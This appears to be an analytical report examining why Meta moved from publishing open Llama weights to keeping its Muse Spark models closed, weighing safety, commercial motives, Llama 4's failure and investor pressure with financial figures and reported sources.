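Meta built Muse Spark from scratch in nine months, according to SuanNi, so training almost certainly began no earlier than July 2025, and the warning signs Wang described must have come later. If those signs led Meta to close the model, a firm plan to do so should date from the autumn of 2025 or later. If the new lab had already decided on a closed model in July for safety reasons, the people in those discussions should have been talking about weapons or loss of control, not just about competitors.

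If safety drove the change, Meta's documents should also contain tests of what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Meta left such tests out of its Muse Spark assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights, which suggests it had already decided to keep the model closed.

If safety drove the change, the models Meta released later should also be the less dangerous ones, and Muse Glimmer fits. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rated the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points on an index of general ability, compared with 36 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone could already download, and 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. But a company protecting its profits would also have started with a small model that rivals had already matched, because giving it away would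 cost the least.

Muse Spark 1.2 is a harder test of the safety explanation. In its July *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out high risk in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity before safeguards. Three months later it published the weights of the next version. According to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026), Meta said the new model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of its risk framework. Safety training added at the end is the kind of protection that held up worse in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. If safety had been the obstacle to open release, Meta should be able to show that the new protections survive an attack on the weights, or that the model is acceptably safe without them.

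The most useful evidence would come from a model for which safety and profit favored different decisions, such as a valuable model that Meta published after it passed its tests, or a dangerous one that Meta withheld despite having no hope of selling it. Muse Wonder is Meta's strongest model and probably its most valuable, so it fits neither case. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited both security and performance.

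## The case that commercial interest drove the change

Meta may be keeping Muse Wonder's weights private simply because customers will pay to use the model. But Meta also wanted to make money in 2023 and 2024, when it was giving its best models away. A commercial explanation of the retreat therefore has to cover why free weights used to be good business for Meta and what had made them worse business by 2025.

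### Why free weights suited an advertising company

Advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2025, the last quarter before the memo, according to *Meta Reports Second Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026). Publishing the weights of its best model would therefore not have undercut Meta's main source of income, as it would have for OpenAI.

Meta did stand to gain from releasing models openly. Outside developers wrote tools for Llama and found cheaper ways to run it, and Meta could use their work in its own apps. Zuckerberg still valued these "feedback loops" in July 2026, when he told investors that open releases get outsiders invested in Meta's infrastructure and bring back improvements (Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

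Zuckerberg also worried about depending on another company's platform. Most people use Facebook and Instagram on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, and Meta later said this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022 (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*). In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg called building within Apple's limits one of his "formative experiences". If a single AI company controlled the models every app needed, Meta could be in the same position again.

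Avoiding dependence on OpenAI is a better reason for building a model than for publishing one, since a good model of its own frees Meta from OpenAI whether or not anyone else has the weights. Publishing the weights helps only if it leads developers to settle on Meta's technology, so that tools and chips come to suit Meta's models. By 2026 Zuckerberg was talking less about open standards and more about owning the "full stack", meaning the data centres, chips, low-level software and models. Wallace suggests this ambition may come from the same quarrels with Apple and Google.

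### Commoditising the complement

Free weights could also lower the price of something that Meta's customers buy alongside advertising. Economists call products that people use together, such as printers and ink, complements. When ink gets cheaper, people will pay more for a printer, so a printer company benefits when ink becomes a cheap commodity. A company that deliberately brings this about is commoditising its complement.

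In an example with invented numbers, a shop will pay up to $100 a month for an online campaign. It needs an AI model to write and draw the adverts, and space on Instagram to show them. A model company charges $40 for the AI, which costs $5 to run, so the shop has at most $60 left for Meta. Meta then publishes the weights of an equally good model. Hosting companies compete to run it, the price of the AI falls to about $5, and Meta can charge up to $95 for the same space. With a million such shops, Meta gains up to $35 million a month.

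Now suppose Meta could also sell AI to two million software developers who never buy adverts and would each pay $40 a month. If it keeps the weights private, it earns $35 from each of them after costs, or $70 million a month. If it publishes them, hosting companies push the price down to $5 and Meta earns almost nothing from the developers. Publishing still brings in $35 million through advertising, but Meta loses the $70 million in profit from developers.

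The calculation changes again if someone else has already published an equally good model. The AI then costs about $5 whatever Meta does, so Meta has little to gain or lose by publishing. The choice therefore matters only when Meta's model is better than every free one.

The example probably exaggerates the benefit to advertising. Meta itself supplies AI tools to advertisers. By July 2026, nine million small businesses were using at least one of its tools for making adverts, and those businesses don't need a cheap model from anyone else.

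### What the new strategy cost

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, equal to more than half of the cash that Meta's operations generated that quarter. It also started offering researchers very large pay packages. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), a July 2025 analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the usual offer at $200 million to $300 million over four years and reported that senior people at OpenAI had turned down offers of $1 billion.

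Capital spending, mainly on data centres and the computers inside them, was far higher. In July 2025 Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year, about $30 billion more than in 2024. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that its forecast for 2026 had reached $135 billion to $145 billion by October of that year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres to other companies, which helps to pay for them. Meta had no such business, though in July 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was building one.

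| Billions of dollars | April to June 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 47.5 | 60.8 |
| of which advertising | 46.6 | 59.4 |
| Research and development | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| Pay in shares | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Capital spending | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Spending on buying back its own shares | 10.2 | 0 |

These figures come from Meta's results and cover the whole company, so not all of the increase went to AI models. Free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion the following quarter.

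The 2025 column doesn't fit well with a simple version of the commercial explanation. In the quarter before the memo, Meta bought the Scale stake and still spent $10.2 billion on its own shares, so it wasn't short of money. But it did expect its costs to rise. On the day of the memo, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that expenses would grow faster in 2026 and that capital spending would rise by a similarly large amount again.

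Zuckerberg made the biggest spending commitment after the memo but before Muse Spark launched. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026 that at the end of 2025 he had agreed to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion" before seeing the new lab's models. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), the chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". By the time Meta had to decide whether to publish Muse Spark's weights, it had much more at stake than it ever had with Llama.

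### Investors wanted a return

On the July 2025 call, JPMorgan analyst Anmuth tied his question about open source to Meta's push for "even greater returns on your significant infrastructure investments". A TechCrunch report that month described Meta as under pressure to earn money beyond advertising. It said closed models would give the company more ways to do so, but this was the reporter's inference, and no one at Meta had said it.

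Li said on the same call that she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, and that Meta was "not really thinking about external use cases" for its data centres (Meta's July 2025 call). So if Zuckerberg had a commercial motive for the memo, he was probably protecting products that Meta hoped to have in a few years.

Investor pressure over Meta's spending grew in late 2025 and 2026. Newsday reported that Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when it announced its spending plans, and that shareholders seemed more worried than analysts. That month, according to Longport's paraphrase, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta could use any surplus capacity to offer an API or computing services to outsiders, though it had not started doing so. On Meta's July 2026 call, one analyst asked which of the new businesses would be first to show a material return on capital,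 and another asked how a return to open source fitted with "all this discussion around monetization". Sharma and Kyal (2026), writing for S&P Global that August, noted that investors were increasingly interested in spending discipline.

Investors can't outvote Zuckerberg, but he still needs them because Meta pays its researchers partly in shares and took on $24.9 billion of new long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026.

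Zuckerberg's statements to investors don't fit the explanation that Meta closed its models to reassure them, since a company with that motive would be expected to tell them about the change. He told them in July 2025 that his thinking had not particularly changed, and in October he still described Meta's approach to them as "advancing open source AI" (Meta's October 2025 call).

### Meta starts charging for its models

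*Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, took the private preview of Muse Spark's API in April 2026 as a sign that Meta would compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta opened the API to the public on 9 July 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had never before charged businesses for access to its models, according to Quartz (2026).

Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.25 per million it produced. Zuckerberg put this at roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Meta, once the open alternative to OpenAI, had become a cheap closed competitor.

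Meta's API documentation describes a "contributor" tier, which is much cheaper for customers who let Meta train future models on their requests and the model's answers. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists the contributor prices for Muse Spark 1.3 as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. A developer who sends 10 million tokens and gets back 2 million would pay $21 at the standard price and $1.40 as a contributor. Meta gives up $19.60 in exchange for the data, which suggests that it values the data. Meta gets neither money nor data from someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately.

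On the July call, Zuckerberg had explained that selling access was attractive because he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly" (compute is the raw processing power of Meta's data centres). In April 2024 he had told Dwarkesh Patel that openness would stop making business sense if the model became the product. Muse Spark was clearly a product once it had a public price list, but Meta had made the model closed three months earlier.

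### Free-riding and DeepSeek

Llama's licence let nearly any company free-ride, meaning benefit from Meta's spending without sharing the cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, did so in January 2025. It released several smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1, and had made some of them by training Llama on R1's answers.

R1 itself was based on a large model that DeepSeek had trained, not on Llama, so DeepSeek overtook Meta among open models largely without using Meta's weights. DeepSeek could still learn from Meta's papers on how it built Llama, but keeping the weights private would not have prevented that.

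Dylan Patel and colleagues describe losing the lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek as the "real wake-up call" for Meta. That loss is an odd basis for a complaint about free-riding, because a leader has little to copy from the company behind it. DeepSeek's success probably mattered more because it weakened Meta's reasons to publish. AI was getting cheaper without Meta paying for it, and developers who wanted a free model had a better one than Llama, so fewer of them would improve Meta's technology.

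The best evidence that Meta's leaders worried about free-riding is Zuckerberg's July 2025 remark about "primarily helping competitors". He made it around the time of the change, and he had the power to act on it. But he raised the concern as an open question, only about very large models, and named no competitor.

Zuckerberg tends to treat Chinese labs as a reason to release models openly. His August 2026 essay argued for American open-source AI and criticised American restrictions that he thought benefited foreign labs, as Nolan reported. Two weeks earlier, an analyst had asked him whether Meta could save money by relying on other companies' open models. He replied that those models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that it would be risky for Meta to depend on the decisions of other companies and policymakers. He had therefore considered free-riding on others and rejected it, but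 there is much less evidence that he closed Meta's models because he feared others would free-ride on them.

### Advertising still pays for nearly everything

Advertising supplied almost 98% of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when it launched Muse Spark. Its apps earned only $1 billion from other sources, mostly paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions. At $4.25 per million tokens of text its models produce, Meta would have to sell about 235 trillion tokens a quarter to earn another $1 billion, which would still be less than 2% of its revenue. It seems strange to abandon a well-known strategy for so little revenue.

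A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that Meta was acting on what it hoped to earn later, and that it can make money from a model without selling access to it. Zuckerberg told investors that daily users of Meta's assistant had risen by 60% since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark. More than a million businesses a week were using Meta's agents to talk to customers or complete sales, and he wanted to charge for such agents by results, as Meta does for adverts. He argued that models for these jobs need a different mix of skills from other laboratories' models, and that building them would give Meta a lasting advantage. Publishing the weights would give much of that advantage to anyone with a rival assistant.

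The gains in advertising are weaker evidence. Li reported that improvements to Meta's systems had raised conversions on Facebook, such as purchases after someone sees an advert, by 15.7%. Those gains came largely from systems that analyse users and rank adverts, which Meta can keep private while publishing a language model. Much of the rest was still a plan, and Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the personal assistant at the centre of that plan did not exist yet.

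### Selling access to an open model

Zuckerberg has argued that Meta can publish weights and still sell access. He told investors that someone has to run the models, and that a company that has the computers to run them and does so efficiently will keep an advantage, so open source "doesn't take away from the API opportunity".

He is right that Meta can do both, but competition from other hosts would make selling API access much like selling computing power, which he says has the lower margin. Meta could protect the higher margin with a licence that stops other companies from hosting the model, or by publishing only models it no longer expects to sell for much.

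### More than one motive

Meta could have had both commercial and safety reasons, and Zuckerberg gave both in the same answer in July 2025. The important question is whether either reason would have been enough alone. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that even a perfectly safe release had to help Meta. By that standard, passing every safety test would not have been enough for Meta to release Muse Spark openly.

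In July 2026 Zuckerberg said an open model takes more work because outsiders use it for many things and it has to be well-rounded, whereas a model for Meta's own apps can be more "jagged" (very good at some tasks and poor at others). He had wanted the new lab to be "uninhibited" while it built the most intelligent models it could. This reason, which concerns neither danger nor revenue, is plausible for closing the first Muse Spark in April, when hardly anyone outside Meta could build on it, but poor for keeping version 1.1 closed in July, since customers of a public API also use a model for many things.

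### What a company protecting its sales would publish

If commercial interest governs Meta's releases, the company should withhold models that are better than anything available for free. Llama 4 was not, because DeepSeek had already passed it. Muse Spark was better than any free model in April 2026, when *Life After Llama* reports that it ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, behind only closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta should be more willing to release small models such as Muse Glimmer, though a safety policy would often favor releasing the same ones.

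Commercial and safety motives should be easier to tell apart by the timing of open releases. A company protecting its sales would release a model openly once it had a better one to sell, and sooner if free rivals were catching up, because the old model would be losing its value anyway. A company worried about misuse would wait until its tests and protections were good enough, whether or not a successor was ready.

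A licence designed to protect Meta's business would let researchers, hobbyists and small companies use the model freely, because they pay little and may improve it. It would restrict large companies and anyone selling access in competition with Meta. Muse Spark Open came with commercial limits. Such limits do nothing for safety, because a person trying to make a weapon doesn't need a hosting business or a large revenue.

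Embarrassment explains Meta's decision to withhold Behemoth better than commercial interest does. By July 2025 Meta had finished training the model but had delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to the report that BusinessGhana reprinted. Behemoth may have been a model that nobody would pay for, in which case Meta had few sales to lose by giving it away.

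## The case that Llama 4's failure drove the change

In January 2025, while Llama 4 was still in training, Zuckerberg said that Meta had built Llama 3 to make open source competitive with closed models. He added, "Our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison 2025). Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April, but they did not lead. By August Zuckerberg had put new people in charge, and they had reportedly dropped the largest Llama 4 model and started a new one from scratch.

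Llama 4's failure could explain the retreat even if Meta had not already found a dangerous capability or planned to sell its models. There is good evidence that the managers responsible lost their authority because of the failure, but much less evidence about why their replacements would want a closed model.

### Scout and Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. When someone asked Zuckerberg why he had chosen a weekend, he replied, "That's when it was ready." The Information had reported that Meta repeatedly delayed the launch because Llama 4 fell short of internal expectations, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

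Both models used a mixture of experts, a design new to Llama. Some layers of such a model contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a component called a router picks which of them process each token. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts layers send every token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. Scout has 109 billion weights and 16 experts, and also uses 17 billion per token. The computer still has to hold all the weights in memory, but it does much less arithmetic per token.

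Meta said in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half as many active weights. It also claimed that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, the length of several dozen novels.

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, collects Meta's own test results, which do show an advance over Llama 3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Maverick scored 69.8%, against 49.0% for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model. On recent programming problems, it scored 43.4% against 27.7%. Maverick used about one twenty-fourth as many active weights. The gap was much smaller before the final stages of training, when Maverick scored 85.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the Llama 3 model scored 85.2%.

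Maverick did respectably in independent tests. Artificial Analysis first gave it 49 points, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek V3, then raised its score to 50 after it began accepting correct answers in a format it had been marking wrong. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports these scores and says that hosts charged as little as a tenth as much for the new models as OpenAI charged for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that the research group was tracking at the time.

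Llama 4 did badly on long documents. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow a complicated plot. On stories of 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta was advertising Scout for texts more than eighty times as long.

Llama 4 also had no reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Rivals were using such models to get top scores on mathematics and coding tests. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that a reasoning version of Llama 4 would come out "at some point", but that people using Meta's apps would rather have a good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one. Favoring speed is sensible for a WhatsApp assistant, but it was unlikely to produce the leading model he had promised in January.

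Llama 4's licence gave people and companies based in the European Union no right to build on it, because the models handle images as well as text. Meta had therefore excluded some developers from its open models before anyone reported discussions about closing them.

### The LMArena ranking

Many readers first judged Maverick by its position on LMArena, a site where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o.

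The score belonged to a version of Maverick that developers could not download. Meta said in the small print that it had given LMArena an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. Two days after the launch, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Meta had not explicitly broken the rules, but LMArena promised to tighten them and published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder reported that the experimental model's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with plenty of emoticons.

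LMArena then tested the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd, whereas the experimental version had ranked second. Ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because neighbouring models often had very close scores and several widely used models also ranked low. The experimental version still ranked fifth after LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, so its high rank wasn't due only to presentation.

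Meta had also had many chances to find out what LMArena's voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in a single month before the launch. LMArena allowed a few large developers to test models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Picking the best score inflates the result even if no model is tuned to please voters. If a company submits 27 equally good models and luck in the voting gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. That could lift a model a few places but hardly from 32nd to second, so tuning probably accounts for most of the difference. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but LMArena independently confirmed in its statement that the two versions of Maverick differed.

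Meta did not deny it. A spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". To show how little the ranking meant, Zuckerberg told Patel later that month that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would rank near the top. He added that optimising for such tests had misled Meta before, and that it now judged models mainly by how people used them in its assistant.

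A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, which would have invalidated its scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He thought people were seeing uneven quality because the companies hosting the models had not finished setting them up.

In January 2026, as he was leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account goes further than Meta's admission about LMArena, but it does not confirm the story about test questions. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have known about the fudging only second-hand.

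### Behemoth

Behemoth mattered more to Meta than either model it released. Behemoth used 288 billion of its roughly two trillion weights at each step, and Meta had trained Maverick partly to imitate it. In April 2025 Meta called Behemoth one of the world's smartest language models and said it outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science tests. Meta's broader claim to lead the field covered only models without reasoning. Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", which suggests he did not think Maverick was.

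Nearly everything known about Behemoth after that comes from anonymous sources. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) includes accounts from the Wall Street Journal's sources. Summaries such as BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* and Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* include accounts from the New York Times' sources.

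| Date | What happened to Behemoth | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Meta announced its size and some test results, and said it was still training | Meta |
| 29 April 2025 | Zuckerberg said it was "coming up" | Zuckerberg |
| May 2025 | Meta's internal release target had slipped from April to June, and then to autumn or later | Unnamed people, to the Wall Street Journal; Meta declined to comment |
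| July 2025 | Meta had finished training it but held it back because it performed poorly, and testing had stopped when MSL started work | Unnamed people, to the New York Times; Meta replied only about open source in general |
| August 2025 | Wang's team had abandoned it and was building a new model from scratch | Unnamed people, to the New York Times |

Meta never released Behemoth. As late as 2 April 2026, The Next Web (2026) was still describing it as repeatedly postponed, not cancelled.

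The Journal's sources said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff wondered whether it improved on earlier versions enough to be worth releasing. Some worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims about it. Both accounts could be true, since a model can beat others on a few mathematics and science tests and still disappoint in general use. Meta's executives had never set a public deadline for the release. OpenAI's GPT-5 was also behind schedule, and Anthropic had not released the Claude 3.5 Opus it had promised the year before.

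In July 2025 Dylan Patel and colleagues blamed Llama 4's failure on two design choices, as well as on the training data and the project's management.

One design choice limited attention, the process by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation ordinary attention requires, so Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in most layers each token could be related only to earlier ones in its own block. A reasoning model may write pages of working that run across many blocks, so the model could fail to use earlier steps in its argument. The analysts believed Meta lacked the long-document tests that would have exposed this problem in time.

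The other concerned the router. At first, each expert picked the tokens it would process from a large batch. This keeps all the experts equally busy but works badly when the model answers a user, because it then writes one token at a time and the experts have very little to choose from. Partway through training, Meta switched to the usual method, in which the router picks experts for each token. The analysts thought the result was clearly worse than if Meta had used that method from the start.

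During training, Meta also switched its main source of data from public collections of web pages to pages it had gathered itself, and struggled to clean them and remove duplicates. Its researchers were pursuing competing ideas, and no one had the authority or judgement to choose between them. All this is outside analysis, but it agrees with the Journal's report that training problems were holding Behemoth back.

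### The old team loses control

The Journal reported in May that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for Behemoth's lack of progress and were considering significant management changes. This is valuable evidence because it appeared a month before Meta hired Wang, so it could not have been invented afterward to justify that decision.

The first changes were mild. Meta split its generative AI group into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, and made Al-Dahle joint head of AGI Foundations, according to ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay*. Al-Dahle had been responsible for Llama 4, and he was still helping to run the work on its successors.

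Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, stopped overseeing the generative AI group after the botched Llama 4 release, people familiar with the matter told CNBC (*From Llamas to Avocados*, 2025). LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. Huang reported in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* that by August Meta was planning its fourth reorganisation of AI in six months. Meta gave the job of building its most advanced models to TBD Lab, a small group inside MSL under Wang. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* names five of the lab's expected leads, all recent hires who had worked at Google, Apple or OpenAI.

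The old team almost certainly lost its position because of Llama 4. CNBC's sources also called the "flub" a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's pivot, but by "pivot" they may have meant the whole change of strategy, including the hiring spree, rather than specifically the move away from open weights.

### From a weak model to a closed one

Behemoth's weakness was a good reason not to release it, but not a reason to close the next model, which Meta hoped would be much better. A company recovering from a flop might well have released a strong open model to win back the developers it had let down. Closing the weights also would not have fixed what went wrong, because none of the mistakes that Dylan Patel and colleagues describe had anything to do with openness.

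Zuckerberg's behaviour also counts against a direct link. By 29 April he had seen Maverick's reception, the dispute with LMArena and the model's 32nd-place ranking, yet he still defended openness to Dwarkesh Patel. He said that one advantage of open source was having a community "who can poke holes in your stuff". If the failure changed his mind about openness, it did so later, as Behemoth was delayed and new staff joined.

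The new hires are the most obvious link between Llama 4's failure and the change. CNBC reported that leaders of MSL and some of Meta's expensive recruits had questioned the open-source strategy and favoured a more powerful proprietary model. By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. Both companies keep their best models closed, so a preference for proprietary models would fit these recruits' backgrounds.

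But where people used to work is weak evidence of what they believe. Nat Friedman, who took charge of MSL's products, had run GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source software. More importantly, Dylan Patel and colleagues listed the chance to build the best family of open-source models among Meta's attractions for recruits that July. If they were right, some of the new team may have joined expecting to publish their work. Even if Wang and his colleagues had no attachment to openness, they would still have needed a reason to prefer closed weights, and Zuckerberg would have had to accept it.

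Starting over made the change easier. MSL did not have to finish Behemoth or keep the Llama name, and nobody outside Meta had yet built a business on its next model. The new group was also secretive by Meta's standards. CNBC's sources said that members of TBD Lab didn't use the company's internal social network and worked like a separate start-up. That secrecy may have made them less willing to publish weights. But a new team could also have chosen to release its weights, and DeepSeek had already shown that a new laboratory could build a reputation that way.

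Another bad open release would also have been humiliating. Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, LMArena could test the public version and show within a week how much worse it was than the advertised one. If the model had been closed, Meta could have replaced it quietly. There is some evidence that people at Meta were thinking about how the next model would be received. In December 2025 CNBC's sources said the model, code-named Avocado, was going through performance testing meant to ensure it would be well received, and that its release had slipped to early 2026. A Meta spokesperson said training was going to plan, with no meaningful changes in timing. None of the sources said that fear of embarrassment was why the model might be closed.

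Llama 4's failure set off spending that Meta then needed to earn back, which could also have led it to closed weights. If so, the failure explains why Meta changed course in 2025, and the spending helps explain why it chose closed weights.

Embarrassment over Llama 4 can't explain much of Meta's decisions after April 2026. Muse Spark was well received, and outsiders could test it through Meta's products even without the weights. If Meta had closed the model only because it feared another flop, it could have released the weights then, but it kept version 1.1 closed too.

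## When Meta's new lab turned to closed models

A dangerous model could have caused Meta's turn to closed weights only if the model came first. Wang's division, MSL, started work around the beginning of July 2025. In January 2026, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told journalists in Davos that MSL had delivered its first high-profile models internally that month. He said the team was "basically six months into the work, not quite even", according to *Meta Celebrates New Pre-Release AI Model Delivered Internally*. By then, people at the lab had been talking about a closed model for about half a year.

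Nearly everything known about those talks comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They gave fairly consistent accounts of what Meta was considering but said much less about why.

### The first two months

The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 14 July 2025 that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* reproduces the opening of the story. Siegler noted that a reporter at The Information backed up the story. The discussion took place the week before the report, when the lab was at most two weeks old. Zuckerberg's memo about being "careful" with open releases came about three weeks after the discussion.

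Meta replied that its position on open source was unchanged, but did not deny that the discussion had happened. TechCrunch, in the story that BusinessGhana reprinted, cautioned that any change was only under discussion and would need Zuckerberg's approval.

Neither Siegler, TechCrunch nor OODA Loop passed on any reason from the two people for making Behemoth's replacement closed.

Around the time Zuckerberg announced the lab, the Times reported that Meta's executives had also discussed "de-investing" in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Quartz. They were presumably unhappy with Llama's quality or cost, since fear of how outsiders might use its weights would be an unlikely reason to switch to a competitor's model.

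In August, when Zuckerberg divided MSL into four units, Meta was still debating internally whether to abandon open source, according to Business Insider, as cited in EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures*. The lab had given up on Behemoth by then. Bloomberg later reported that Zuckerberg had scrapped the model "in pursuit of something new", as quoted in Peters's *Meta might charge for a future AI model*.

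### Avocado

Meta code-named the new model Avocado. 凤凰网's *Meta弃用“牛油果”“芒果”等AI模型水果代号* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider, identifies it as the model Meta launched as Muse Spark, so we can compare what people said about Avocado with what Meta eventually released.

Meta said little publicly about Llama's future that autumn. CNBC observed that Zuckerberg had devoted a whole section of his opening remarks to Llama on the January 2025 earnings call but mentioned it only once on the October call.

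On 9 December CNBC reported that Avocado "could be" proprietary, citing an unstated number of people familiar with the matter. Meta's reply addressed only the reported release delay, not whether the model would be closed.

CNBC's sources attributed the change of strategy to the failure of Llama 4 and to DeepSeek, saying some people at Meta were upset that its R1 model had incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture. This is direct evidence that free-riding bothered people at Meta, though the sources did not say whether Zuckerberg was among them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Zuckerberg was still calling openness fundamental in April, so resentment of R1 cannot have been enough to change his mind.

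The next day, Wagner and Griffin (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech* that Avocado would probably appear in the spring and might be a closed model that Meta could control tightly and sell access to. They also relied on an unstated number of people familiar with the plans, who described Wang as an advocate of closed models.

The reporters wrote in their own voice that Zuckerberg was turning to a model Meta could monetise. They attributed to their sources only that Avocado might be closed and that a closed model can be tightly controlled and sold, not that Zuckerberg closed it to make money. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) has the commercial reading in its headline, which an editor may have written. "Tightly controlled" could also describe a safety measure, though nobody in the story connected it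 with one.

Some other outlets made the reports sound more definite than they were. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* said Meta was expected to launch Avocado as a closed model. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* was more careful, noting that CNBC and Bloomberg had both written only that the model "could" be proprietary. If the sources were right, Meta had not yet made a final decision in December.

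Wagner and Griffin's sources also said that the lab was distilling from three open-weight model families: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's researchers were using these competitors' models to train one that Meta might not release openly, although some of its staff resented DeepSeek for using Llama.

### Quarrels and departures

The best-documented quarrel inside Meta that autumn was over the new model's purpose. Bosworth and Cox, the chief product officer, wanted Wang's team to train it on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the apps' feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with other companies' models before working on products. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) summarises the dispute from a New York Times story of 10 December. The Times also reported that Bosworth had been asked to find $2 billion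 for Wang's team by cutting the proposed budget of Reality Labs, which makes Meta's headsets and glasses, but Meta disputed that request.

The quarrel does not clearly support the commercial explanation. Cox and Bosworth wanted Meta's existing business to benefit quickly, but no source described either of them as pressing for closed weights. Wang reportedly favoured closed weights and resisted working on products so soon. Both positions would make sense if he hoped to sell a leading model, because customers will pay much less for one that has fallen behind, or if he simply wanted to run a laboratory like those at OpenAI and Google.

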